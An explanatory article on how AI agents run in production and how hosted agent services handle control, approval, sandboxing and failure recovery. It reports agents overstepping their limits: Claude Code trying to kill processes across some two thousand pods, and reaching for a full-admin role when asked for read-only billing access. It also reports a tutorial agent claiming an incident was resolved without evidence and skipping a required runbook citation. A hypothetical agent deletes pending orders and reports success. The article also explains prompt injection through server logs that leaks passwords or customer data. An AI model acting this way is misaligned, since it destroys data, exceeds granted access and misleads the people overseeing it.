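# Reliability and control of AI agents in production environments

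## Coding assistants and agents that run on their own

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out, and the model sees the result before it picks the next one. Many software developers know agents as coding assistants, which edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Companies now also use agents in production environments, the live systems that serve real users and hold real data. There an agent may investigate an outage, restart a server or change a record when nobody is awake to check. Reliability means that the agent does its task consistently and predictably, and that its failures stay small. Control means that people can limit what the agent does, notice when it goes wrong and repair the damage.

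The word "agent" has no settled meaning. In *Building effective agents*, Willison complained in 2024 that most people who use it assume everyone else shares their definition. He made an exception for Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of the AI company Anthropic, who distinguished workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs the process and its own use of tools. A nightly script that has a model summarize the error log and then emails the summary is a workflow. If the model can go on to open a second log or restart the server, depending on what the first log contained, the system is an agent, and nobody can list its actions in advance.

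### One pass through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a description of the working directory and the user's message. It sends this to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for the program to do something, such as run a command that prints a file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message with no tool call and control goes back to the user. That message is only the model's account of what changed, and Bolin points out that the main output is often the changed files themselves.

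The tutorial *Build an SRE incident response agent with Claude Managed Agents* (Bhat, 2026), written by an Anthropic engineer, shows a complete run of an agent that does site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping live services running. The agent starts without a human prompt, when it receives the text of an alert that a checkout service has restarted seven times in five minutes. The model, one of Anthropic's Claude series, lists the directory and reads the log, which shows the service filling its 128 megabytes of memory and crashing about two minutes after each start. It then finds the memory limit in the deployment file. Its first attempt to edit the file apparently fails, because it next copies the file to a writable location. The model raises the limit to 512 megabytes and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it joins the main code. It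 asks for approval, gets it, merges the change and reports that the incident is resolved.

The alert and the code repository were stand-ins, so no real service recovered. The agent announced the resolution as soon as the merge went through, though it had no evidence that the crashes had stopped and no tool for checking. The team instructions that Bhat had loaded also required every such pull request to cite the runbook (the team's written procedure) that the agent had followed. The printed pull request cites none, even though the task was short and had only a handful of rules. The fix itself looks sensible, and newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, the one used in the tutorial.

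### The software around the model

The harness is the software that runs the loop, carries out tool calls and selects the model's input. In the checkout run, the harness sent file commands to an isolated computer and passed the pull request to Bhat's own program.

The harness manages the context window, the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that one model call can handle, input and output together. Each pass sends the history again, so a long investigation fills the window. Codex then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter version. Suppose an engineer wrote at the start that the agent must leave the payment service alone until the nightly settlement finishes. If the shorter version omits that instruction, the model continues without it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* acknowledges the general problem that it is hard to know which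 tokens later steps will need.

They keep the full history outside the model's context window, in a log called the session. The harness only adds to this log, so a colleague who arrives at nine can read what the agent did at 2:14, even if that information is no longer in the window.

Code that the model writes usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. If a cleanup script contains the wrong path, it deletes only the sandbox's copy of the files. But the sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to Codex's own command-line tool, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. Even if the sandbox has no flaws, an agent can still cancel a customer's order through a tool connected to the live order system.

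The credential behind that call, the password or access token that lets its holder act in a system, determines whether the call succeeds. In OpenAI's *Build an SRE agent for incident response*, the agent's token for the code repository is read-only and stays outside the sandbox. An attempt to merge a change with it would return an error.

Credentials also separate production from staging, a copy of the live system that a company keeps for testing. Deleting the orders table in staging means someone has to spend an afternoon reloading test data, but deleting it in production loses the real orders. Often the two commands differ only in the address and the credential.

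Prompt injection is text that an outsider plants in material an agent will read, so that the agent follows the outsider's instructions. It works because the model receives instructions and data together as text. Slides in USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response* describe how this could be used against agents that handle incidents overnight. An attacker gets an application to log a malicious command, perhaps by typing it into a search box. When an incident occurs, the agent reads the log, follows the command and leaks passwords or customer data. Every web server's log contains text from outsiders, so an agent that investigates outages cannot avoid reading it.

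### From a model API to hosted services

Over about three years, model makers took over more and more of this surrounding software. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) begins in 2023, when the company's API (the interface through which other programs call the model) took a prompt and returned a completion. A developer who wanted an agent had to write the loop, run the tools and store the history. In 2025, OpenAI released the Codex command-line tool and Anthropic released Claude Code, both coding agents with the loop built in. Anthropic then packaged Claude Code's harness as the Agent SDK, a kit that developers could build into their own products. Bhat and He (2026) point out in *Anthropic's Applied AI team on the Evolution of Agentic Surfaces* that these developers still had to host the agent, supply its credentials and scale it for their customers. Anthropic takes over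 that work too with Claude Managed Agents, in beta since the spring of 2026. The customer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent. OpenAI's *Agents API* offers the Codex harness on similar terms.

### A person between the output and its effect

A developer who uses an assistant in a code editor works alongside it in what GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* calls "synchronous sessions". By contrast, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* recommends the hosted service for tasks that run for minutes or hours and for runs that start on a schedule.

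| | Coding assistant at a developer's desk | Hosted agent in production |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The developer's own computer, on a local copy of the code | The vendor's servers, with the sandbox there or on the customer's machines |
| What starts it | A message from the developer | An alert, a schedule or a request from another program |
| Who watches | The developer, who can stop it at any point | Often nobody during the run; the session log allows a check afterwards |
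| Whose credentials it uses | The developer's | Credentials set aside for the agent, or those of a user for whom it acts |
| How long it works | Usually minutes between messages | Minutes to hours |
| When its output takes effect | After the developer has reviewed, merged and released the change | At the tool call itself, unless an approval step holds it back |
| How a failure shows itself | A failing test or an odd change on the screen | An alarm, a complaint, or wrong data that somebody finds later |

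Many products fit both columns. Anthropic launched unattended runs of Claude Code in April 2026. The first example in its *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) begins "Every night at 2am" and has the agent attempt a bug fix and leave a draft pull request. These runs happen in the cloud, even with the developer's laptop closed, but they use the developer's accounts. The agent's code changes and chat messages carry the developer's name, and the agent can use every service the developer has connected unless the developer removes it. Anthropic also warns that the run history lists a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, so a blocked network request that kept the agent from finishing appears only in the transcript. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent can also start on a schedule or in response to an event, but GitHub limits every session to 59 minutes.

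Coding assistants can also reach live infrastructure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives examples from the company's own staff. In one long session, Claude Code tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another, it was asked for read-only access to billing and tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier, a second model that checks each action before it happens, stopped both attempts.

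Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start with that classifier in place of the permission prompts, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

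Microsoft's incident agent for its Azure cloud seems to have moved the same way. In October 2025 Microsoft wrote that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Microsoft's current setup guide, *Step 4*, describes two settings for incident response plans. In Review, the agent asks before it acts, and in Autonomous, it acts within its permissions without asking. Autonomous is the default, although newcomers following the guide select Review for their first test. The October statement and the guide may not cover exactly the same setting.

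The risk from an agent depends mainly on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect, and much less on where the agent runs or what kind of product it belongs to. An agent running unattended in a data center changes nothing in production if it only opens a draft pull request. An assistant on a laptop can empty a database table while its user watches, if it has the password and doesn't have to ask for approval. Researchers at Princeton argue that agents need to be more reliable the more they act without human review.

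*Build agents that run automatically* (Pertschuk, Kaplan and Ma) describes two agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor. One starts when an incident alert arrives, reads the logs and sends the on-call engineers a pull request with a proposed fix. The other rates pull requests by risk and approves the low-risk ones by itself. The paper presents the two separately, but if a company chained them, the second agent could approve a fix it rated as low-risk before anyone had read it.

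It also matters how a system enforces human approval. In Bhat's tutorial, only the prompt tells the agent to wait for approval before merging. The program that handles the agent's tool calls doesn't check for approval and would carry out any merge request it received. In OpenAI's guide, the agent has a tool for proposing a rollback (a return to the previous version of the software), but the program doesn't answer that call until a responder presses a button. Even an approval only records the decision, and the agent has no tool that performs the rollback.

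### An agent at 2 a.m.

The sample incident in OpenAI's guide begins with an alert that 18.7% of requests to a checkout service are failing. The agent finds in the bundled test data about 782 failed checkouts a minute, a recent code change that cut the maximum number of connections from 64 to 8, and an earlier outage with the same pattern. It then proposes a rollback and waits for a response.

An agent with broader access might work for an online shop. At 2 a.m., while the on-call engineer is asleep, the monitoring system detects a rise in server errors and starts an agent session. The agent can read logs, restart a service, roll back a release and change the database.

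The harness handles reading logs, restarting a service, rolling back a release and changing a database as tool calls that differ only in name, but their consequences are very different. Reading the logs changes nothing, though it exposes the model to any text that outsiders have put in them. A restart drops the requests in progress and may hide the fault for an hour. A rollback restores the previous version of the software, which is usually safe unless the new release also changed the database in a way that the old version cannot read. A change to the database can destroy the only copy of some data.

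Agents on the market already do much of this. In a 2025 demonstration, Microsoft deliberately released bad code to production, and its agent detected the slowdown and switched back to the healthy version without human involvement. Microsoft advertises that the agent can apply well-known fixes automatically so engineers can "get back to sleep". Microsoft says the product also blocks all delete operations, whatever permissions the agent holds, a safeguard the shop's agent lacks.

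Suppose the agent finds in the logs that the errors began at 1:40, three minutes after a release, and that several hundred orders have since become stuck in a "pending" state. It should roll back the release and leave the orders for someone to handle in the morning. If it instead mistakes the pending orders for the cause and deletes them, the error rate still falls, because the checkout service no longer fails on them, and the agent reports the incident resolved. The error graph looks much the same in both cases, so the deletion may go unnoticed until customers ask where their orders are.

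## How a hosted agent service runs a task

The machine that runs the shop's agent can fail, just as the checkout service can. If it fails right after the agent requests a rollback, the release system may be carrying out the rollback or may never have received the request. A person or program has to find out which before the work can continue. Companies that host their own agents have to solve this problem themselves, while a hosted service handles much of it for them. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of how Claude Managed Agents does this, including a first design that the company abandoned.

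### The single-container design

At first, Anthropic put the session, the harness and the sandbox in one container, an isolated unit in which a program runs with its own files and libraries. This let the harness edit files directly, and the engineers did not have to design interfaces between separate services. But the session record was also stored in the container, so when a container failed, the session was lost.

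In the shop's case, the agent's container might run out of memory after the agent has spent ten minutes reading logs, traced the errors to the 1:40 release and requested the rollback. The release system runs on other machines and may well finish the rollback, but the agent's reasoning and the record of its request would be lost. A new agent would have to start again from the alert, and might see the error rate already falling without knowing why.

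Containers that stopped responding without crashing were almost as troublesome. Engineers could follow a session from outside only through a live stream of its events, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and an offline container all looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, which often held a customer's data. In practice, Anthropic writes, "we lacked the ability to debug".

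The design also assumed that whatever the agent worked on was in the container with it. Customers who wanted an agent to reach systems in their private cloud network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

### One session in the new design

Anthropic then separated the session, the harness and the sandbox. The session became an append-only log outside the container. The harness also moved out of the container and now stores no data whose loss would matter. It calls the sandbox the way it calls any other tool.

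The separation works because the model receives the history again on each pass through the loop, and any harness can rebuild that history from the log. A newly started harness can therefore continue a session that another harness has been running.

Suppose the shop uses this service. Before the outage, it defined an agent (with a model, instructions and tools) and an environment that sets up the sandbox. When the alert arrives, a small program that the shop runs creates a session and sends it the alert text. The program and the service then exchange events, as Anthropic's *Session event stream* explains. The program sends messages, approvals and interruptions, and the service sends back the agent's messages, tool calls and status changes.

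A harness reads the alert from the log, calls the model and records each step with `emitEvent(id, event)`. No sandbox needs to exist yet. When the model asks to run a script that counts errors per minute, the harness calls `execute(name, input)` with a tool's name and input, and gets text back. A container starts from a standard recipe, `provision({resources})`. The harness has no information about what is behind the tool's name. Anthropic says it could be a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator.

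Most tools that change production are outside the sandbox. The shop could offer the rollback as a custom tool, which its own program carries out. That program receives the model's request as an event, calls the release system, and sends back the result as another event. The agent can also reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. If the shop has set an MCP tool to require confirmation, the session lists the calls that need an answer and stays idle while the engineer is asleep.

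A session that has finished its work goes idle as well. According to Anthropic's *Session operations*, the status "terminated" applies only to sessions that hit an unrecoverable error or that the customer has archived. When a session goes idle, the service saves a checkpoint of the sandbox, including its files and installed packages. The engineer can then ask at nine, in the same session, which orders the agent looked at. Deleting a session permanently erases its events and its sandbox, so a shop that deletes old sessions every night would also lose the record of what its agent did.

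The engineer can interrupt a running agent. The model's response stops at once, but the interruption can take longer to apply during a tool call and may come too late to prevent a deletion. The session then goes idle with the same stop reason as a turn that ended on its own, so a program that reads only the stop reason would record the interrupted run as finished.

The new design also made sessions start faster. Under the old one, every session had to set up a container, copy the code repository and start its processes before the model could respond, even if the session never ran any code. Now the model can begin as soon as the harness has read the log. Anthropic reports that the time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile, the wait that only the slowest one in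 twenty sessions exceeds.

Anthropic gives no absolute times, so it is hard to say how noticeable the median drop would be. The bigger drop among slow sessions makes sense if container setup caused most of the long waits. Both figures measure speed, not correctness, and they probably matter more for a chat product than for an agent that runs overnight.

### When the sandbox dies, and when the harness dies

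Suppose the container crashes at 2:12, in the middle of the script that counts failed checkouts. The harness runs outside the container, so the crash doesn't stop it. It treats the crash as a failed tool call and passes the error to the model as text. If the model tries again, the service builds a new container from the recipe and the run continues. The log still holds everything the agent has read. Files the agent wrote in the old container are probably lost, because the checkpoint Anthropic describes happens when a session goes idle, and this session was still running the script.

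The crash doesn't directly affect the shop's database or web servers, which run on other machines. But a script in the sandbox may have been changing them when the crash happened. If the script had restarted three of eight servers, the error returned to the model might show only that the call failed. It would be safer for the model to check the state of the servers before running the script again, but the `execute` interface doesn't require this.

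Now suppose the sandbox is fine but the harness crashes at 2:15. The service starts a replacement with `wake(sessionId)`. The replacement fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event. The agent loses at most the step it was working on, whereas the old design would have lost the ten minutes of investigation.

If the old harness had passed on the rollback request and crashed before recording the result, the log would contain the request but no result. Anthropic's engineering post doesn't say whether the replacement harness sends the request again, waits for a result or reports an error to the model.

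According to the documentation, the shop's program answers each custom tool call by its ID, and a second result for the same call has no effect. This keeps the log consistent, but the shop's program could still carry out the action twice, for example if it also restarts and finds the call still open. Repeating a rollback to the same version may be harmless, but repeating a refund costs money.

Other failures never reach the model. After a temporary error, the session retries automatically, and an event in the log marks the retry. Anthropic's *Reference*, which lists every event type, also includes one for sessions that end with an unrecoverable error. If a session ends this way at 2:20, no agent is left working on the outage, so the shop's program should watch for this event and wake the engineer.

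The shop's program can also lose its connection. A new event stream delivers only events that occur after it opens, so Anthropic tells customers to open the new stream first, then fetch the full history and skip any event that appears in both. A program that only reopens the stream could miss an approval request that arrived during the gap, and the agent would then wait for approval while the program waited for the next event.

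### When the history no longer fits

When a long investigation fills the context window, Managed Agents compacts the conversation and records an event in the log at that point. The harness can still read any part of the full history with `getEvents()`. It can continue from where it last stopped reading, go back to just before a particular event, or reread the context before acting. Anthropic kept storage separate from the choice of what the model sees because it could not predict what future models would need.

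An omission can therefore be repaired, but only if something triggers a search of the log. If compaction drops the instruction about the nightly settlement, the instruction is still in the log, perhaps as the third of nine hundred events, but the model has little reason to look for it.

Such a rule is probably safer in the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions in the agent's definition. The system prompt stays fixed for the whole session, and the documentation describes compaction as applying to the conversation history. On recent models, the shop can also add system-level instructions partway through a session, such as when the settlement is running late.

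OpenAI's *Compaction*, a guide to the technique in the company's general model API, explains that the shortened history contains an encrypted item that the customer cannot read, which carries the important state forward in fewer tokens. If the Agents API uses the same format, an engineer cannot check directly whether the settlement rule survived compaction. The session's saved items still include the original message, but the agent's next actions may be the only sign of whether the model still has the rule.

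### OpenAI's Agents API

OpenAI opened its hosted agent service in public beta on September 10, 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) includes a sample request for an agent to investigate a rise in server errors over the last 30 minutes, have subagents analyze deployments, errors and dependencies, and save its findings with a recommended mitigation.

OpenAI divides the work much as Anthropic does. It runs the Codex harness on its own servers. A session holds the agent's configuration, conversation and saved work. The environment is the sandbox or computer where commands run, and an agent that doesn't need files or commands can do without one. A message to an idle session starts a turn, which is one cycle of work. A message sent during a turn steers it, so an engineer who wakes at 2:20 can tell the running agent to leave the orders alone without stopping it first.

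The main agent can hand parts of its work to additional agents, called subagents. Each has its own context, so a subagent can read thousands of log lines without filling the main agent's window. According to OpenAI, up to six can run at once by default. They share the environment's files and inherit the main agent's MCP tools and the credentials for those tools.

If the shop connects a restart tool through MCP, every subagent can restart the service, and two of them might do so a minute apart. Subagents can't use function tools, which the customer's own program runs, so the shop could limit the rollback to the main agent by offering it as a function tool. In the log, a completed "wait" step doesn't mean that the subagent has finished its task.

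OpenAI lists recovery among the things it manages. Its guide for customers who supply their own sandbox, OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle*, is more specific about the limits:

- If the sandbox disconnects in the middle of a turn, a tool call can fail even though the turn completes. The service doesn't restart a command that the disconnection killed.
- A replacement machine doesn't get the old one's files back, even under the same environment ID. The customer has to save them separately.
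- After a process crash, the service doesn't guarantee that it will recover input that was still waiting.

The last limit could affect the alert itself. If the alert gets lost before the agent starts, the investigation never begins, so there is no failed one for anyone to find. OpenAI advises customers to check the outcome of the request or session before they retry. It also lets them attach a key to each message and reuse it when they resend after a timeout, so that the same alert doesn't start two investigations. The key doesn't cover the tool calls that follow from the message.

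In a sandbox that OpenAI hosts, files last from turn to turn as long as the sandbox exists. OpenAI may delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or connection signals. When a turn completes, the service makes permanent copies of whatever the agent put in the outputs folder. If an agent waits until the end of a turn to write up its findings and the turn breaks off, it may leave nothing in that folder.

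### Sandboxes and tools on the customer's side

Both companies let customers run the sandbox themselves, for instance to keep files inside their own network or to use larger machines. The vendor still runs the harness. With Managed Agents, the customer runs a worker, a program that watches a queue at Anthropic. The worker claims a waiting session, runs each tool call locally and posts the result back, according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*. OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a similar program inside the customer's environment, which opens an outgoing connection and receives commands over it.

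Some data still goes to the vendor when the customer hosts the sandbox. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* says that files and repositories don't leave the customer's perimeter, but the documentation adds that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic, because the model needs them to decide what to do next. The shop may keep the whole log archive on its side, but any log line the agent reads goes to Anthropic and becomes part of the session. OpenAI likewise warns that using a self-hosted sandbox doesn't make its service eligible for zero data retention, an arrangement under which the vendor stores none of the customer's content. A customer that wants to keep the sessions too can now run the whole Managed Agents service on its own infrastructure.

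When the customer's machine is unavailable, an Anthropic session with no worker to claim it stays in the queue instead of failing. OpenAI waits up to five minutes for the sandbox to connect and then fails the request. The failure is more useful for the 2 a.m. agent because a program can respond to it by calling a person. An alert in Anthropic's queue could wait until morning unless the shop also monitors whether any worker is listening.

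A self-hosted sandbox determines where the agent's code runs. Anthropic also offers tunnels for a common case in which the agent runs in the vendor's cloud but needs to query a database behind the customer's firewall. The customer installs two programs in its own network. One opens an outgoing connection through Cloudflare, a network company, and the other passes each request to the right MCP server, the program that offers the database to the agent as a set of tools. The customer doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming connections. Cloudflare can see when data flows and how much, but cannot read it.

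According to Anthropic's *MCP tunnels*, tunnels are still a research preview with no commitment on uptime or support, and Cloudflare does not guarantee the connection's availability either. An agent that can reach the order database only through a tunnel may therefore lose access during an incident. Customers who host the sandbox can avoid the tunnel by having their worker expose the database as a custom tool.

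### AWS, Google and Microsoft

The large cloud companies sell similar services, and two have moved theirs out of preview. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did so in June (*AgentCore harness is now generally available*, 2026). Its harness works with models from any provider, and a customer can switch models during a session, for example to plan with one and write code with another. AWS also lists recovery from failures among the harness's functions, but doesn't say in the announcement what the harness recovers.

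Microsoft followed, making its hosted agents generally available by August, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Agent Framework Harness and Hosted Agents Reach General Availability* (2026). Google's closest equivalent, the Managed Agents API, entered preview in May, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Google has since made other parts of the platform generally available, including sandboxes for shell commands.

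AWS and Microsoft both advertise stronger isolation than ordinary containers provide. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let code in one container reach another. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds new features to help developers build agents faster* (2026) says each session gets a microVM, a small virtual machine. Windows Report's *Microsoft Launches Hosted Agents in Foundry Agent Service Public Preview* describes a similar arrangement at Microsoft. This isolation protects customers from each other's agents.

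| Service | Status in late 2026 | Harness | Where the agent's code runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Managed Agents | Beta | Anthropic's, for Claude models | Anthropic's cloud or the customer's machines |
| OpenAI: Agents API | Public beta since September 10 | Codex | OpenAI's cloud, a partner's or the customer's machines |
| AWS: AgentCore harness | Generally available since June 17 | AWS's, for any model | A separate microVM for each session |
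| Google Cloud: Managed Agents API | Entered preview on May 19 | Google's Antigravity, among others | Google's cloud; shell sandboxes generally available since September 9 |
| Microsoft: Foundry hosted agents | Generally available by August | Microsoft's Agent Framework | A separate virtual machine for each session, with lasting storage |

### What the service guarantees

These products all promise that a run can continue after a component fails. Anthropic's is the most fully documented. Its log remains after the harness and sandbox are gone, and another harness can continue the run from it. This is valuable to a company whose agents work for hours, but Anthropic's first attempt suggests that it is harder to build than it looks.

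The vendors promise much less about the quality of the work. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports that the service raised task success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in internal tests on generating structured files. OpenAI quotes a customer, the software company Ciridae, whose evaluation score went from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. The 10 points is only the best case, and the quotation includes no description of what the evaluation measured. Neither result is much evidence of how well an agent would choose between rolling back a release and deleting orders.

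The status reports don't settle that question either. OpenAI tells customers that an idle session doesn't mean the turn succeeded, and that even a completed turn "does not guarantee every tool succeeded". In the shop's worst case, the agent deletes the pending orders, every tool succeeds, and the session goes idle with a complete and accurate log. A harness crash between the diagnosis and the deletion wouldn't have helped, because the replacement harness would have read the mistaken diagnosis in the log and continued from there.

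## Why model makers sell agent infrastructure, and the case for keeping it separate

A company can still write its own loop around a model API and host everything itself. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that most companies shouldn't, because a harness has to change whenever the model does and maintaining one rarely improves a product. Critics, some of whom sell competing products, say the model's supplier shouldn't also hold the agents' history and permissions.

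### Harnesses that go out of date

Engineers writing a harness build in guesses about what the model can't do on its own. When a better model comes out, some of those guesses become wrong, and the code based on them may hold the new model back.

Anthropic's usual example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to end long tasks early as it approached the limit of its context window, even though it still had room. Engineers sometimes call this "context anxiety". Anthropic's team added resets to the harness to clear the window. When the team ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the early finishes had disappeared, so the resets were no longer needed. Anthropic calls them "dead weight". They may also do harm, since each reset is another chance to lose something like the instruction about the nightly settlement.

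Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports results on BrowseComp, a test of how well agents find information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its compaction budget. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. An engineer who had tested only Sonnet 4.5 would have wrongly concluded that a larger budget wouldn't help the next model either. Some of the gain is probably unrelated to compaction, because the newer models are also better at searching.

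The same post has better evidence that the harness matters, from a test that changed only the harness. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter tool output before reading it, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

Still, the harness doesn't have to come from the model's maker. Anyone who read Anthropic's post could delete their own context resets, and any harness can offer a model a tool for running code. The maker's advantage is probably timing, since it can adapt the harness to a model before release. OpenAI promises customers versioned access to new harness features with each model launch. A fair test of a vendor's harness would run the same model in it and in a good independent harness, on the same tasks. Anthropic's 10-point gain was over a standard prompting loop, which is a much weaker baseline.

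Anthropic advises developers to keep asking what their harness can stop doing, and applies this to boundaries as well as to aids such as resets. Removing boundaries seems riskier. The online shop might require approval before its agent deletes orders because nobody can get the orders back, however good the model is. Anthropic partly allows for this by recommending reversibility as a test for which actions need a user's confirmation. It also says that high-stakes actions may still deserve their own tools, because a harness can check calls to these more easily than commands on a general command line.

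Outdated assumptions about what a model can do can also make a system less safe. A company that gives its agent a token with narrow permissions assumes the model can't do much damage with it, and Anthropic warns that this assumption becomes less reliable as Claude improves.

### Work that doesn't set a product apart

Anthropic estimates that developers spend months building the infrastructure for a production agent before users see anything. Its Applied AI team says maintaining a harness is overhead that, for most organizations, "doesn't differentiate their product". This is plausible for the shop, whose customers choose it for its goods and prices.

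Every, a company running only dozens of agents, still found their infrastructure hard to maintain. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent's Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Every's own account, the agents ran on rented virtual machines with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Staff had to watch them constantly, repair crashes by hand and log in again when tokens expired. Every then moved to Anthropic's Managed Agents so that its small team could work on what the agent does for people in Slack. Arcade, which sells tools for agents, sees a critical gap in Anthropic's design but agrees that the infrastructure is harder than the model.

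The most concrete example of time saved comes from Sentry, which makes error-tracking software. According to Anthropic, one engineer there took weeks instead of months to connect Sentry's debugging agent to a Claude agent that writes the fix. Other figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic advertises that teams launch agents ten times faster, but one customer it quotes reports a threefold speedup. Notion, which makes workplace software, says an early prototype cut about twelve hours of work to twenty minutes. Anthropic selected these customers, and they don't explain in the quotations how they measured the time or what they would have built otherwise.

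Ciridae, an OpenAI customer, at least compares the service with a system it had already spent a long time trying to speed up. It reports that the Agents API cut its waiting times to a quarter, mainly by handling subagents better. All of these claims are about how quickly a team can build an agent or how quickly the agent responds.

### What the services cost

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of $0.08 per session-hour on top of the usual charge for tokens. Anthropic measures the time to the millisecond and counts it only while the session is running. If the shop's agent works for one hour and then waits nine for the engineer to approve a rollback, the fee is $0.08. An agent that ran without a break for a year would incur about $700 in session fees.

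OpenAI charges no extra fee for the Agents API, so the customer pays only for the tokens and tools the agent uses in the same ten hours. A customer who supplies the sandbox still pays for it. Alibaba Cloud's rival service has charged 0.5 yuan an hour since August 2026, or 5 yuan for ten hours, plus model use.

The runtime fee is small next to the tokens. Anthropic works through a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000:

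| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | $0.25 |
| Output tokens | $0.375 |
| Runtime | $0.08 |
| Total | $0.705 |

Runtime makes up about 11% of the total, and tokens would make up a larger share for a busier agent. Anthropic also sells plain containers for running code at $0.05 an hour beyond a free allowance, so much of the 8 cents may pay for computers. The profit more likely comes from model use, since one long task can take hundreds of model calls. This is an inference from the price lists, which don't show costs or profits.

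Managed Agents customers also give up the 50% discount on tokens that Anthropic offers through its Batch API for requests that can wait. In the example above, half the token cost is 31 cents, almost four times the runtime fee. A company with its own harness could use the Batch API for parts of a job that can wait, such as summarizing several thousand old support tickets, though an agent that needs each answer before it can take the next step could hardly use the discount.

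### Frontier and the fight over business software

OpenAI entered this market on February 5, 2026, seven months before it released the Agents API. It launched Frontier, a platform that large companies use to build, deploy and manage agents. Frontier connects agents to a company's databases, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications, and gives each agent an identity with its own permissions. Intuit, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first customers.

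Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*, reads the launch as a bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise". The new products from OpenAI and Anthropic alarmed investors in companies such as Salesforce, Workday and Microsoft, many of which charge per user. If a Frontier agent can handle a sale without anyone opening Salesforce, a customer may question paying for so many users. This analysis describes what could happen, and the launch is not evidence that customers have cancelled anything.

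Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, rejected this reading, saying that OpenAI wouldn't build everything itself and that Frontier could help software companies reach large customers. Simo had previously run the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where teams spent months integrating AI tools that didn't work together. But even under Simo's account, other companies' software would reach the customer through OpenAI's platform. Salesforce and Microsoft are betting instead that customers want agents inside the programs that already hold their data.

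OpenAI also needed to catch up with Anthropic and Google, which had a better reputation with business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents*. (Axios has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.) To support its pitch, OpenAI cited an unnamed financial firm whose client-facing team got "90% more time back" and an unnamed technology company that saved 1,500 hours a month in product development. The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

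Cloud companies threaten model makers in a different way. AWS's harness runs models from any provider, so its customers can replace Claude or GPT with little change to the surrounding software. A model maker that also supplies the harness is harder to replace. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives this as a motive, but the incentive follows from how the products work, and it would explain why OpenAI doesn't charge for its harness.

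Model makers still need cloud providers to reach customers. When Managed Agents launched in April, it ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, which The Decoder's *Anthropic launches managed infrastructure for autonomous AI agents* called a potentially significant limitation for companies that use several clouds. Anthropic now also lists the service in beta on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, but its pricing page still says that clouds operated by partners don't offer it. A Bedrock customer would have to check whether it is available.

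### Lock-in and the supplier as auditor

Frontier's launch also started an argument among developers. InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches Frontier, a Platform to Build, Deploy, and Manage AI Agents* quotes a Hacker News user who asked why a company should tie its automation to one model supplier when models change so fast. The user concluded that customers should make sure they can leave a supplier, and preferred a neutral control plane, meaning software that manages agents and their permissions whichever model they use. Anthropic also starts from the fact that models change fast, but concludes that customers should let the model's maker keep up with the changes.

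If the shop left its vendor, the agent's history would be harder to move than its definition. The definition is a prompt, a list of tools and some limits, and tools that use MCP should work with other vendors' agents. The history accumulates as sessions on the vendor's servers. Anthropic's service can also run a scheduled process called "dreaming", which looks for patterns in past sessions and saves them as memory for later ones. After a year, that memory might include which alerts are usually false and which fixes worked. With OpenAI, part of a compacted history may be in an encrypted form that no other company's model could use.

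An older model's notes may be worth less than they seem, though. Anthropic compared the notes that two of its models kept while playing a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had written 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillars, and was still in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had ten well-organized files and had won three gym badges. A company that switches models may prefer to have the new model go through the original logs, so the session history probably matters more than the notes.

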